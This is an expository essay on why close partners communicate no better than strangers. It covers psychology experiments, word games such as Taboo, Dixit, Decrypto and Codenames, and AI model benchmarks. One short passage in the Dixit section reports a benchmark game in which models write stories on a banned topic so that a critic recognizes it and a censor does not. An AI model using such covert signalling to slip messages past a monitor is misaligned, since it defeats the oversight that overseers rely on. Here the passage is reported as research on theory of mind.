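In *Egocentric processes in communication and miscommunication*, Keysar describes a misunderstanding with his wife. She asked him about a Haggadah, the book Jewish families read from at Passover. He took this as a request for information, answered "Of course" and went on looking around. His wife, who doesn't know Hebrew, had meant that they should buy one in English. She thought this was so obvious that he must have understood, and she didn't speak to him for a couple of days.

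Savitsky and colleagues argue that such misunderstandings are a particular risk between close friends and others who are close. People expect a stranger to see things differently, so they keep track of the stranger's view. With a friend they relax and use their own view as a guide. In the hidden-object task, guessers looked at the hidden object about as often whether the giver was a friend or a stranger. But when the giver was a friend, they took longer to turn from it to the right object, and they picked up the hidden object on 24 percent of trials, compared with 15 percent when the giver was a stranger.

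Savitsky and colleagues tested whether speakers make the same mistake. They wrote 20 ambiguous phrases, each with four possible meanings. "What have you been up to?" could express irritation that someone is late, interest in how they are, suspicion of an affair, or a playful guess about a surprise party. Two couples sat in a circle, facing away from each other. One person read out ten phrases, trying to convey a particular meaning for each, while the other three chose among its four possible meanings. The speaker then estimated how many phrases each listener had understood.

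With 60 students who came in well-acquainted pairs, speakers expected their friend to do much better than the strangers. The friends did only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance. With 24 married couples, who had been married for 14.4 years on average, spouses did no better than strangers. Both sides thought otherwise:

| Confidence, from 0 to 10 | Spouse | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
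| Speaker's confidence of being understood | 6.27 | 5.00 |
| Listener's confidence of having understood | 6.17 | 5.18 |

Confidence did not predict accuracy for either role. The bias may begin early, since *Closeness-communication bias* (University of Konstanz) describes children aged four to six who overestimated what their caregivers knew.

But the test with phrases gave closeness little chance to help. The speakers read fixed words to their spouse and the strangers at the same time. They could vary only their tone of voice, and couldn't use a shared memory to explain what they meant, as a speaker in normal life could by saying "Remember your sister's party?" The results show only that spouses are no better than strangers at reading each other's tone in an unfamiliar game, not that they communicate no better in general.

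### Sharing most of what one knows

Sharing a lot of knowledge with a partner can mislead a giver. In a 2007 experiment, Shali Wu and Keysar had givers learn names for unfamiliar shapes. The guessers had learned either most of the names or only a minority, and the givers knew how much their partners had learned. When partners shared most of the names, givers used names more often, including names that only they had learned. Live Science reports in *Study: Familiarity Can Muddle Communication* that guessers in these pairs were twice as likely to ask for clarification.

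This looks like egocentric bias, but a sensible giver could do the same if it were hard to remember which names the guesser had learned. Suppose there are 20 shapes, and a description in ordinary words works 60 percent of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Guesser knows 15 names | Guesser knows 5 names |
|---|---|---|
| Success if the giver always uses names | 75% | 25% |
| Success if the giver always describes | 60% | 60% |
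| Better policy | Use names | Describe |
| Success of that policy on shapes whose names the guesser doesn't know | 0% | 60% |

The first pair does better overall but much worse on the five shapes whose names they don't share. In a conversation, the guesser can ask what a name means, but a Codenames guesser can't ask about a hint, so a giver with a very similar partner has more reason to check that the partner knows what the hint depends on.

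### Friends and strangers at Taboo

In the party game Taboo, one player describes a target word for a partner to guess, without using five obvious words. If the target is Johnny Depp, the forbidden words might include "actor", "movie" and "pirate". This should favor friends, who can refer to things only they share. Pollmann and Krahmer mention a scene in the film *Four Christmases* in which a woman describes a miniskirt as "the thing I am not allowed to wear to Supercross", and her husband guesses it immediately.

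Pollmann and Krahmer ran two studies in Dutch. In the first, each student named a friend, and the researchers randomly assigned the student to email descriptions of ten targets either to that friend or to another student's friend. The guessers could not ask questions before answering. In the second, 53 pairs played face to face, with no time limit and a small prize for the best team. Descriptions that contained a forbidden word did not count.

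| | Friends | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| **By email** | | |
| Correct answers, out of 10 | 6.19 | 5.77 |
| Giver's prediction | 7.30 | 7.03 |
| Words used per correct answer | 54 | 48 |
| **Face to face** | | |
| Correct answers, out of 10 | 8.08 | 7.12 |
| Prediction before the game | 7.06 | 5.86 |
| Words used per correct answer | 34 | 36 |

By email, friends did not do significantly better than strangers, nor did they need fewer words. Givers were too optimistic about both friends and strangers. Unlike the speakers in the study by Savitsky and colleagues, they were no more overconfident with friends than with strangers, possibly because they had time to think about what they wrote.

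The comparison may be skewed because 99 percent of friends answered the email but only 74 percent of strangers did. If the strangers who answered were the more willing and capable ones, the comparison understates friends' advantage. Pollmann and Krahmer got almost the same result when they replaced missing scores with each group's average, but this assumes that the people who didn't answer would have done as well as those who did.

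Friends did have a clear lead face to face. Most of it had nothing to do with understanding, though. A pair could lose a point in three ways:

| Average number of targets lost | Friends | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Giver used a forbidden word | 1.48 | 2.24 |
| Pair gave up | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Pair accepted a wrong answer | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Forbidden words account for about 0.76 of the 0.96-point difference between the groups. Friends may have been more careful because they cared more about winning. On a 5-point scale, they rated their motivation at 4.2, compared with 3.8 for people who had just learned they would play with a stranger.

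Pollmann and Krahmer review other comparisons, with mixed results. In a 1994 study, friends described map routes to each other more accurately than strangers did, but used more words. In a 2009 study, married couples did no better than strangers at describing abstract shapes and photographs of unknown children, but accuracy was often 100 percent, which left no room for improvement. Male friends were about 50 percent better than male strangers at guessing what the other had been thinking during a recorded conversation. Their advantage seemed to come from moments when they talked about events outside the laboratory.

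### What a close partner offers a giver

Evidence from Taboo suggests that a shared past mainly gives the giver more hints to choose from. In the email study, 14 percent of descriptions for friends used knowledge that only the two shared, such as "If I go shopping for clothes or shoes I go to the (target word)" for a city. These descriptions succeeded 59 percent of the time, as often as the same givers' other descriptions. The private knowledge may still have helped if givers turned to it when the forbidden words had ruled out everything easier.

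The face-to-face games fit this second reading. Only 3 percent of descriptions that used private knowledge contained a forbidden word, compared with 17 percent of the others. Descriptions that used private knowledge also led to the correct answer slightly more often. Pollmann and Krahmer caution that these figures rest on few cases. Private knowledge didn't make descriptions shorter, perhaps because it takes a few words to bring up a memory.

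Taboo also lets a giver make up for a lack of shared history by saying more. The emailed descriptions averaged 27.5 words, enough to give a stranger several clues that anyone in the country would understand. A Codenames giver has only one word. If "Supercross" is the only hint that separates SKIRT from the rest of the board, the wife in the film can use it but a stranger can't. Closeness could therefore matter more for one-word hints than it did in these experiments, provided the giver is thinking of something the partner remembers. None of the studies of friends and spouses limited the giver to a single word.

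## Hints that one listener understands and another does not

If a hint works because of what the giver and the receiver share, a third person who hears it but shares less with the giver should understand it less well. Psychologists have tested this by letting outsiders listen to conversations meant for someone else. Several party games also rely on this difference, with rules that let a giver score only if one player understands a hint and another doesn't.

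### People who overhear a matching task

In 1989, Michael Schober and Herbert Clark compared guessers with people who only overheard the conversation. In their task, the giver and guesser can't see each other but have the same cards, which show abstract figures made of geometric pieces. The giver describes the figures one by one so that the guesser can put the cards in the right order. Over several rounds, the descriptions get shorter. In an example from *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, a long description of someone skating with both arms out becomes "the ice skater".

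The overhearers tried to arrange the same cards. Even those who heard the whole conversation did worse than the guessers. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, add that overhearers who started listening in the third round did worse still. Both groups of overhearers did far better than chance.

The latecomers had missed the rounds in which "the ice skater" got its meaning. But overhearers who listened from the start also made errors, probably because they couldn't ask questions. When a guesser doesn't recognize a figure, the giver keeps trying until that guesser does, and then moves on whether or not an overhearer has understood.

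Boyce and colleagues estimated the two effects separately. They showed 196 outsiders the written conversations from ten games whose players had settled on unusual names for the figures, either in the original order or shuffled. Reading them in order multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.24, and having played in the original game multiplied the odds by a further 4.35. If 60 percent of outsiders understood a description in shuffled order, about 77 percent would understand it in the original order, as would about 94 percent of the original guessers. The second effect may not come only from the chance to ask questions, because the original players may also have tried harder.

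Outsiders can still understand many descriptions. In another of their experiments, 60 people read single descriptions without the earlier conversation and chose the right figure out of 12 in 62 percent of cases, compared with 8.3 percent for random guessing. Their accuracy depended more on the figure than on whether the description came from the first or last round. They also did better when a description resembled those other groups had used, probably because such descriptions relied on associations most people share.

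*Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* describes a study by Jean Fox Tree in which overhearers understood descriptions of shapes better from a conversation than from a monologue. A follow-up suggested that this was because they heard the shapes described from more than one perspective.

Overhearers are hard to shut out completely. In 1987, Clark and Edward Schaefer asked pairs to hide their meaning from a listener, who could often identify the right objects anyway.

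### Connections and the player who blocks

In the word game Connections (not the newspaper puzzle), players must give a hint on every turn that one listener understands and another does not. Parikh and Ghosal (2026) describe the rules in *Improvisational Games as a Benchmark for Social Intelligence of AI Agents*. One player, the setter, thinks of a word and reveals its first letter, and the others work together to find it. One of these guessers thinks of any word that begins with the revealed letters and gives a clue to it. The clue succeeds only if a fellow guesser names that word and the setter can't, and the setter must then reveal another letter.

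Suppose the setter's word is CATAMARAN and only the C is showing. "Garfield like?" is a poor clue, because the setter will immediately say "cat". A very obscure clue would stump the setter, but probably the other guessers too.

To find the right difficulty, let n be the number of guessers, including the giver, and p the chance that any one player works out the clue.

1. The setter misses it with probability 1 − p.
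2. The n − 1 other guessers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so at least one of them gets it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.
3. The clue works if both things happen, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹).

If q stands for 1 − p, this probability is q − qⁿ. It is highest where its slope, 1 − nqⁿ⁻¹, is zero, so the best p is

p* = 1 − (1/n)^(1/(n−1))

| Guessers, including the giver | Best p | Chance that the clue works |
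|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 53% |

With more guessers, the giver can give a vaguer clue, since only one of them has to guess correctly. With a single partner who knows exactly as much as the setter, no clue can do better than 25 percent.

A clue can draw on experience that the giver shares with only one listener. Parikh and Ghosal give the example of "sport I played in high school" as a clue for BADMINTON when only the letter B has been revealed. A setter who doesn't know the giver will probably say "baseball" or "basketball", but an old friend may know the answer. If the friend has a 90 percent chance of guessing the word and the setter has a 20 percent chance (invented numbers), the clue works with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 72 percent. Such clues get harder to find as more letters are revealed, because many people could think of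 a personal clue for a word beginning with C but few could for one beginning with CATA.

These calculations assume that the players' successes are independent, so whether the setter gets a clue does not affect the partner's chance of getting it. This is doubtful when players think alike. If the partner and the setter always got the same clues, none would work, even at p = 0.5. The assumption matters much less for the two friends, because chances of 90 and 20 percent put the result between 70 and 80 percent however the successes overlap.

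An experiment with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, shows that the assumption that the partner guesses independently of the setter can fail badly. Parikh and Ghosal had copies of the model play the setter and two guessers for 19 words. The setter blocked 725 of 1,575 clues, or 46 percent. If the partner had been equally good and independent of the setter, about 25 percent of the clues would have worked, but only 105 did, or 7 percent. When the setter missed a clue, the partner nearly always missed it too.

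Strict scoring accounts for part of this. In one game, the giver was thinking of "xylograph" and both other players answered "xylography", which counted as a miss. Their identical answers also illustrate the problem that copies of one model have no private associations to use against each other. Parikh and Ghosal report that the players did use differences in background when the prompts gave them different professions, ages or cultures and told them about each other's. They give no figures for this, and they doubt that the models would discover such differences unprompted.

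### Dixit and hints that everyone understands

In the board game Dixit, a giver can fail by being too clear. Each player holds six cards with dreamlike pictures. The giver secretly chooses one and offers a hint, which can be anything from a word to a poem. The other players each add a card of their own that fits the hint, someone shuffles the cards, and everyone but the giver votes on which was the giver's. The giver scores three points if some but not all of them guess right, and nothing otherwise.

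*Beneath the Surface* tested seven models from 2025 in a similar game with computer-generated pictures. Over 100 games with four players each, most hints were too easy:

| Giver | Everyone understood | Some understood | Nobody understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 40% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 38% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
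| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 23% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 23% | 2% |

For example, GPT-5 gave the hint "Too many heads of department" for a picture of a dragon with several heads. If three guessers each had an independent 50 percent chance of understanding a hint, some but not all of them would understand it 75 percent of the time. Models that tend to make the same guesses would split less often, but that alone can't explain the results. If the hints had been of the right difficulty, all three guessers should have failed about as often as all three succeeded.

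The researchers then gave two copies of a model the same ten short stories and told each which other player knew them. Their opponents were two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had not seen the stories. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of hints that everyone understood fell by 30 to 50 percent. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a card showing a turkey and alluded to a story about a Thanksgiving dinner, and only its partner recognized the allusion. But the models often referred to a story and made the picture obvious in the same hint, and as givers they scored only about half of the possible points. They also had considerable help, because the instructions suggested using the stories this way.

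In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 shared the stories, but in some games nobody told them so. The models could remember the last three rounds, so a model could in principle notice that another player was referring to the same stories. The researchers read the models' written reasoning for signs of this awareness and scored it from 0 to 1.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, told | Gemini 2.5 Pro, not told | GPT-5, told | GPT-5, not told |
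|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the shared stories | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Share of hints that referred to a story | 96% | 83% | 93% | 20% |
| Average points as giver | 5.4 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

A guesser who saw that "rosebud" fit only the card SLED could infer that the giver must know the film too, but neither model did. The instructions made this inference somewhat harder by warning that other players "might not be familiar with" the stories. Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer, and for GPT-5 the researchers could see only a summary. They did not test people for comparison.

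Gemini 2.5 Pro scored just as well without being told that the stories were shared. It kept alluding to them, apparently because they were in its instructions, and GPT-5 knew them too, so it could follow. The guesser could decode these hints simply because both players knew the stories. Knowing that the stories were shared did affect which hints a giver chose, at least for GPT-5, which mostly stopped using the stories when it wasn't told.

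The same paper's game based on Wavelength had two teams, each with two copies of one model. Each team had its own set of stories. A hint succeeded if the giver's teammate guessed closer to the target than the other team did, and within 12.5 points of it. The six models succeeded 29 to 37 percent of the time. If a hint meant the same to both teams, each would be closer about half the time, so these figures are no evidence that the stories helped. The researchers thought most failures came from misjudging how the teammate would interpret the hint, not from a lack of links to the stories.

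In a last game, an author had to write stories about a banned topic so that a critic would recognize the topic and a censor would not. Gemini 2.5 Pro played both readers, so they had the same associations and differed only in what they knew. The critic had all the author's earlier stories, while the censor had a profile of the author and notes on its own past verdicts. GPT-5 was the best author but averaged only 2.2 successes in ten attempts, compared with 0.4 for a control author that wasn't trying to hide anything. When the profile described the author as disloyal, GPT-5 never succeeded.

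### Decrypto and predicting what an opponent will guess

Decrypto, another board game, gives the two partners a secret to share. In the three-player version that Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025), in *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, used to test AI models, the giver and guesser both see four numbered keywords, such as:

1. star
2. jazz
3. thunder
4. plane

Each turn, the giver draws a secret code of three different digits and offers one hint for each digit. For 2-3-4, the hints might be "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". The guesser and an opponent, the interceptor, hear the hints and try to work out the code, which the giver then reveals. The interceptor never sees the keywords, but can gradually learn that "lightning" and "Zeus" both went with 3. The partners lose if the guesser gets two codes wrong or the interceptor gets two right, and they win if neither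 happens in eight turns.

A pair with identical associations can use very obscure hints. Lupu and colleagues wrote programs that choose each hint from the K words closest to the keyword in an embedding. With a large K, the hints are harder to intercept, and a guesser with the same embedding still understands them. But a guesser with a different embedding, like the interceptor, can't understand them. For "fire", the 50th closest word in GloVe is "oil", which isn't among the closest 1,000 in word2vec. When K was above 128, most games between a GloVe program and a word2vec program ended because the guesser had misunderstood.

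A giver without an identical partner has to estimate how the interceptor will interpret a hint. Lupu and colleagues tested this by asking models, just after they had given their hints, to predict the interceptor's guess. Every model except Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, predicted that the interceptor would find the code on nearly every turn, but it did so on only about 52 percent of turns. They predicted this even on the first turn, when an interceptor has no earlier hints and can only pick one of the 24 possible codes at random. Reminding the models that the interceptor did not know the keywords made no difference.

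Llama's predictions matched the interceptor's guesses less often than the other models' did, but the match rate is a poor measure of taking the opponent's view. A model that always predicts the correct code will be right whenever the interceptor succeeds, which was about half the time. The other models' predictions also didn't fit their own play, since a model that predicted the interceptor would find the code should have chosen different hints.

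The models had a related difficulty as interceptors. Lupu and colleagues asked them to guess the keywords, then revealed the keywords and asked what a second interceptor would have guessed without seeing them. Most models usually understood that the second interceptor could not have known the right answer, but each model repeated its own earlier guess at most 10 percent of the time. The models tested included o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from early 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

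Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games in which people played as both giver and guesser against Llama 3.1 70B. The human pairs won four. The researchers then replayed the games with the same hints and interceptions, but with a model in place of the human guesser. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 17 percent of these games on average, DeepSeek-R1 7 percent and GPT-4o 3 percent. The word2vec and GloVe programs lost every game through misunderstandings.

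The models saw the same keywords as the people they replaced, so they had the information that the hints were meant to rely on. They may have lacked some human associations. A replay also puts a model in much the same position as Schober and Clark's overhearers, because the giver chose each hint for someone else and saw only that person's responses to earlier hints.

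## Learning a particular partner over repeated exchanges

Two people who keep describing the same strange figures to each other soon develop shared names for them, such as "the ice skater". Codenames players get less information about each other, because the guesser can't talk to the giver. But the giver still learns something from every guess about how this guesser thinks, and can use it to choose better hints later.

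### The tangram task

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, argued that the two people in a conversation work together to establish what a phrase refers to. Older theories mostly treated a speaker like an author, who has to choose a phrase that a distant reader can decode alone.

They recorded eight pairs of Stanford students in a card-matching task like the one Schober and Clark later used with overhearers. The 12 cards showed tangrams, which are black figures made from seven simple shapes. Partners could talk as much as they wanted. Each pair played six rounds in about 25 minutes, with the cards in a new order each round. The pairs misplaced only 2 percent of the cards.

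One giver described the same figure like this:

| Round | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" |

On average, givers used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. The number of times they spoke per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. In an example quoted in *Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), a pair went from 54 words and six turns to 11 words in the third round and four in the sixth, with two turns in each of those later rounds.

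The giver in the table needed unusually little help. More often, the partners settled on a description in several steps:

1. The giver proposes a description.
2. The guesser accepts it, by saying "okay" or by letting the giver move on, or shows that it isn't good enough.
3. If it isn't, one of them repairs it. The giver can correct it or add to it. The guesser can ask for more, suggest an extra detail, or offer a different description.
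4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until both accept the result.
5. In the next round, the giver starts from the version they accepted.

For example, one giver said "the rabbit", and the guesser answered with a long "uh". The giver then explained that the rabbit was asleep, with its head pointing down. Another giver tried to describe someone carrying a thing like an upside-down hat. The guesser asked whether this was the guy pointing to the left. In the next round, the giver used the guesser's description, "the guy pointing to the left".

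Such repairs soon became rare. The table shows how often each event occurred, as a percentage of all the figures placed in that round.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser accepted the first description as it was | 18 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| Guesser asked for more | 36 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Guesser added a detail and asked if it was right | 37 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
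| Guesser offered a different description | 10 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Partners came back to a description after accepting it | 35 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |

Descriptions might also get shorter because people become practiced or bored. The original experiment can't rule this out, because every figure came up in every round. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested it with 151 pairs, who played five rounds with ten figures. Five figures were targets in every round, and the other five were targets only once. Partners shortened their descriptions much more for the figures they had already discussed, so practice and boredom can't be the main reason. The partner's responses matter too. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a 1964 experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, in which people shortened their phrases only if the listener could speak in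 return.

### Grounding and least collaborative effort

When a guesser says "okay", the giver gets some evidence that the description worked. Grounding is the exchange of such evidence. In *Grounding in communication* (1991), Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan say that partners can stop once they mutually believe they have understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". People usually set this grounding criterion higher for a phone number, which they may repeat back digit by digit, than for a remark about the weather.

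Partners can meet the criterion without being certain. If the guesser lets the giver go on to the next figure, both can take the last description as understood. They could be wrong, because a guesser may not notice a misunderstanding or may pretend to follow. This is presumably why the partners revisited a third of the descriptions in the first round even after accepting them.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs use the principle of least collaborative effort to explain why a giver might start with a description that needs repair. The principle holds that partners try to minimize the total work they do together, not just the speaker's share. As an invented example, suppose a careful description takes 30 words and always works, while a quick one takes 8 words, works 70 percent of the time and otherwise needs another 20 words from the two partners together. The quick description takes 8 + 0.3 × 20 = 14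 words on average. A giver may also start with a quick description because there is no time to plan a better one, or because trying one out is the fastest way to learn which description this guesser will accept.

Under an older principle, speakers use the shortest phrase that singles out the target, so descriptions should get shorter within a round as fewer figures remain to confuse with it. They did, by 4.6 words per figure in the first round but only 0.4 in the last. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that the number of remaining figures falls just as fast in every round, so the principle predicts equal drops. The comparison is a little unfair, since descriptions in the last round averaged 8 words and couldn't lose 4.6 words with each figure. But the drop also shrank as a share of average length, from about 11 percent to 5 percent. By the last round, the partners seem to have been relying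 on names they had already accepted, whichever other figures remained.

The principle works differently in Codenames because the guesser can't ask for more information. The players can't clear up a misunderstanding together, so the giver has to do more to prevent one when choosing the hint.

### Conceptual pacts

The name "the ice skater" also reflects one way of seeing the figure, which other pairs saw as a ballerina or a person leaning left with a tail. In 1996, Brennan and Clark introduced the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between partners about how to view something. They argued that speakers choose names based partly on their history with a partner, not only on which other objects are present. Two people who have used "loafer" to tell one shoe from several others may keep saying "loafer" when it is the only shoe left, although "shoe" would now be enough.

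Partners don't always reach such an agreement, and they can manage without one. One pair in the tangram task never agreed on how to see a figure, so the giver called it "your monk and my machine-gun". Both knew which figure that was, which was enough to ground the reference.

Pacts can also end. Ji and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that people keep using a name for longer than they need to, but drop it without discussion when the task changes and another name fits better.

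### Whether a pact belongs to one partner

If a pact is an agreement between two people, it shouldn't bind a third. *When conceptual pacts are broken* (2003), by Charles Metzing and Susan Brennan, tested this with listeners who had repeatedly heard a speaker use the same term for an object, such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either that speaker or a new speaker referred to the object by the old term or a different one, such as "the silver pipe".

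| | Original speaker | New speaker |
|---|---|---|
| **Old term** | Fast | Equally fast |
| **New term** | Slower to look at the object | Less of a delay |

When the original speaker changed terms, listeners apparently assumed there was a reason, such as a different object. They had no cause to assume this when a new speaker, who had never said "the shiny cylinder", used another term. Listeners must therefore have remembered who had used the term as well as what it meant.

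This is good evidence for memory of a partner, but weaker evidence for an agreement. Someone who had only overheard the first speaker might be just as surprised by "the silver pipe" without having agreed to anything. The top row of the table also counts against a strict idea of pacts, because a term that belonged to one partnership should have been harder to understand from a stranger. Some researchers therefore speak of precedents, and argue that hearing a term used for an object makes the term easier to understand later, whoever says it. They see a term's history of use and the partners' common ground as separate influences.

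Researchers also disagree about how soon information about the partner has an effect. As in the dispute about hidden objects, the question is whether listeners take the partner into account from the start or only as a correction. *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension* (2025) still calls the matter controversial. Slower looks at "the silver pipe" don't settle it, because a listener could start looking for a second object at once or only after failing to make sense of the phrase.

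A giver can safely conclude only that changing an established term makes communication harder with a familiar partner, and that the established term will often work with a new partner too.

### From one figure to similar ones

A pact could be a label for a single figure, like a person's name. Or it could change how the partners see things more generally, in which case they should also describe similar figures more alike. The study by Ji and colleagues was mainly a test of this. (Their "ad hoc conventions" are pacts between two partners.)

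The researchers grouped similar-looking figures into sets of three, such as three resembling a person walking. Before the game, each participant separately described two figures from each of ten sets. The pair then played five rounds with the remaining figure from each set. Afterwards, they described the original 20 figures again, this time for each other, but without feedback or a chance to ask questions. The researchers turned the descriptions into embeddings and compared the partners' descriptions of figures from the same set.

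After the game, the descriptions were closer by about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means the same direction in the embedding. The gain was small but clearly above zero, and about the same for figures that most people name alike as for figures that people see in many ways. In a separate comparison, people's later descriptions stayed closer to the ones they had used in the game when the two figures looked more alike.

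The gain alone doesn't show that pacts spread. Partners' descriptions might become more alike after any game of this kind, for example because everyone learns what sort of description guessers can use. The main analysis doesn't compare partners with people from different pairs. One of the ten sets also contained three copies of the same figure, which the partners had already discussed, and this could account for some of the gain if the average includes that set.

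Figures the partners had discussed repeatedly offer a better test, because general practice should not favor them. Descriptions from sets containing these figures seemed to converge more than descriptions from sets whose third figure had been a target only once. Ji and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 15.5 and call it strong evidence, but they also report a probability of 94 percent, which is the same as odds of 15.5 to 1, and the 95 percent interval for the difference includes zero. Pacts probably extend to similar figures, but a study that mixes up the pairs could show this more convincingly.

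### From one partner to people in general

A giver who has taught one guesser the label "the ice skater" has also learned a little about everyone else. In 2023, Robert Hawkins and colleagues described this with a hierarchical Bayesian account, in which the giver holds beliefs about each partner and about people in general. Experience with one partner changes the beliefs about that partner a lot and the general beliefs a little. The giver has no specific beliefs about a stranger yet, so they rely on the general ones.

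Suppose, with invented numbers, that a giver thinks it equally likely that 90 percent of people would understand "the ice skater" and that only 30 percent would. The probability that a stranger understands it is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If the first stranger does understand it, the 90 percent possibility becomes three times as likely as the 30 percent one, because 0.9 is three times 0.3. The probability that the next stranger understands it rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

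| Partners who have understood it so far | Chance that 90% of people would | Chance that the next stranger will |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 90% | 84% |
| 3 | 96% | 88% |

The giver can be almost sure that the name will work again with the first partner, so the giver should use the short name with an old partner and start with a longer description for a new one. Once enough partners have understood the short name, the giver can try it on anyone, and the pact has begun to turn into a convention. According to Ji and colleagues, Hawkins and colleagues showed this kind of gradual spread to new partners.

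The account also explains both rows in the eye-tracking table. A listener who has learned that "the shiny cylinder" names the object can expect other people to use the phrase the same way, but has a firm expectation only about the speaker who has used it before. The listener and speaker don't need to have agreed on the name for these expectations to form.

### One update in Codenames

A giver in Codenames can learn from a wrong guess even within a single board. In Connector, the simplified game with pairs of words, Kumar and colleagues found that when a guesser got one word right, the giver's second clue moved closer to the missed word. In one case, the giver hinted at BEGINNING and BRAKE with "stop", the guesser found only BRAKE, and the giver followed with "start".

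This repairs one hint, much as the tangram players did. To do better on the next board, the giver has to work out what the mistake reveals about the guesser. Suppose the giver thinks the guesser is one of two types and considers them equally likely. On hearing "slip", one type thinks of stumbling and picks RECEIPT with probability 0.1. The other thinks of paper and picks it with probability 0.7. The guesser picks RECEIPT. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this guesser is the second type is now

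(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

The giver can use this on a later board. In the earlier example with FALL, DROP, RECEIPT and CHECK, "slip" led a guesser who thought of stumbling to both targets 73 percent of the time, but a guesser who thought of paper only 0.5 percent of the time. Its overall chance of success was 37 percent when the two types were equally likely, and falls to 10 percent once the mistake raises the probability of the second type to 87.5 percent. A dull hint that works 35 percent of the time with either type is now a much better choice than "slip", although it was slightly worse before the mistake.

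The method depends on the list of types. If the guesser is of a third type that is not on the list, the giver may become confident in whichever of the two listed types fits better, even though both are wrong.

### Bayesian agents

Bills and colleagues built programs that do this with word embeddings as the types. Their giver starts by assigning equal probability to four types of guesser, which use word2vec, GloVe, ConceptNet Numberbatch and dict2vec, a dictionary-based embedding. It updates these probabilities after each guess. It then simulates how each type would respond to many possible hints and chooses the hint with the best average result, weighted by the probability of each type.

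The program rates the result of a turn as follows, for a team with nine cards:

utility = team cards found − rival cards found − 9 × (assassin found) − 1

Bystanders count as 0, and the last −1 is the penalty for using a turn. A hint that safely finds one card therefore scores 0, and one that finds two scores 1. If the second card has probability p of being the assassin, the two-card hint scores (1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − 9 − 1) = 1 − 10p on average. This is better than the safe one-card hint only if p is below 10 percent.

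Embedding programs are hard to use with Bayes' rule because each one always makes the same guess in the same position. If a guesser made a guess that none of the four types would make, the probability of all four would drop to zero and stay there. Bills and colleagues avoid this by counting each type's guesses over ten of the random shifts described earlier, with the count for every possible guess starting at one. If a type never picks RECEIPT in ten tries, its count for that word is 1, and if it picks it seven times, the count is 8.

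The researchers tested two versions of the giver, one of which simulated the guessers without random shifts. Each version played 500 games with every guesser. Four of the guessers used the embeddings the giver knew about, and four used others. In half of the tests, they also disturbed the hints before the guesser received them. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Giver | Known guessers | Unknown guessers | Known, disturbed hints | Unknown, disturbed hints |
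|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary giver for each guesser | 92.6 | 71.8 | 37.0 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian, no random shifts | 96.0 | 76.1 | 37.0 | 47.7 |
| Bayesian, with random shifts | 86.0 | 87.2 | 45.0 | 62.5 |

The version with random shifts did much better with unknown guessers. Bills and colleagues think it quickly finds the closest type and then chooses hints that leave room for error. Based on the table, the room for error appears to have helped more than the learning. With unknown guessers and undisturbed hints, learning without random shifts was only 4 points better than the best ordinary giver, and the shifts added another 11. But the shifts lowered the result by 10 points with known guessers, for whom the extra caution was unnecessary.

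But the first row uses whichever ordinary giver did best with each guesser, chosen after the results were known. A giver who had to pick one embedding in advance would have done worse, so learning may be worth more than 4 points. However, the Bayesian givers took care to avoid the assassin, while the ordinary ones treated it like any other wrong card, so some of the Bayesian givers' lead may not come from knowing the partner.

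Bayesian guessers did worse than ordinary ones with unknown givers. Bills and colleagues attribute this to what each side knows. The giver knows the key, so a guess mainly reveals how the guesser thinks. The guesser knows neither the key nor the giver's associations and has to infer both from the same hint. If the hint "slip" seems odd, the reason could be unexpected targets or a giver with unexpected associations. Allowing for random shifts clearly helped the Bayesian guessers only when they played with known givers and the researchers disturbed the hints. In those games, it raised their win rates by 6 to 11 points.

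### Choosing a strategy by its results

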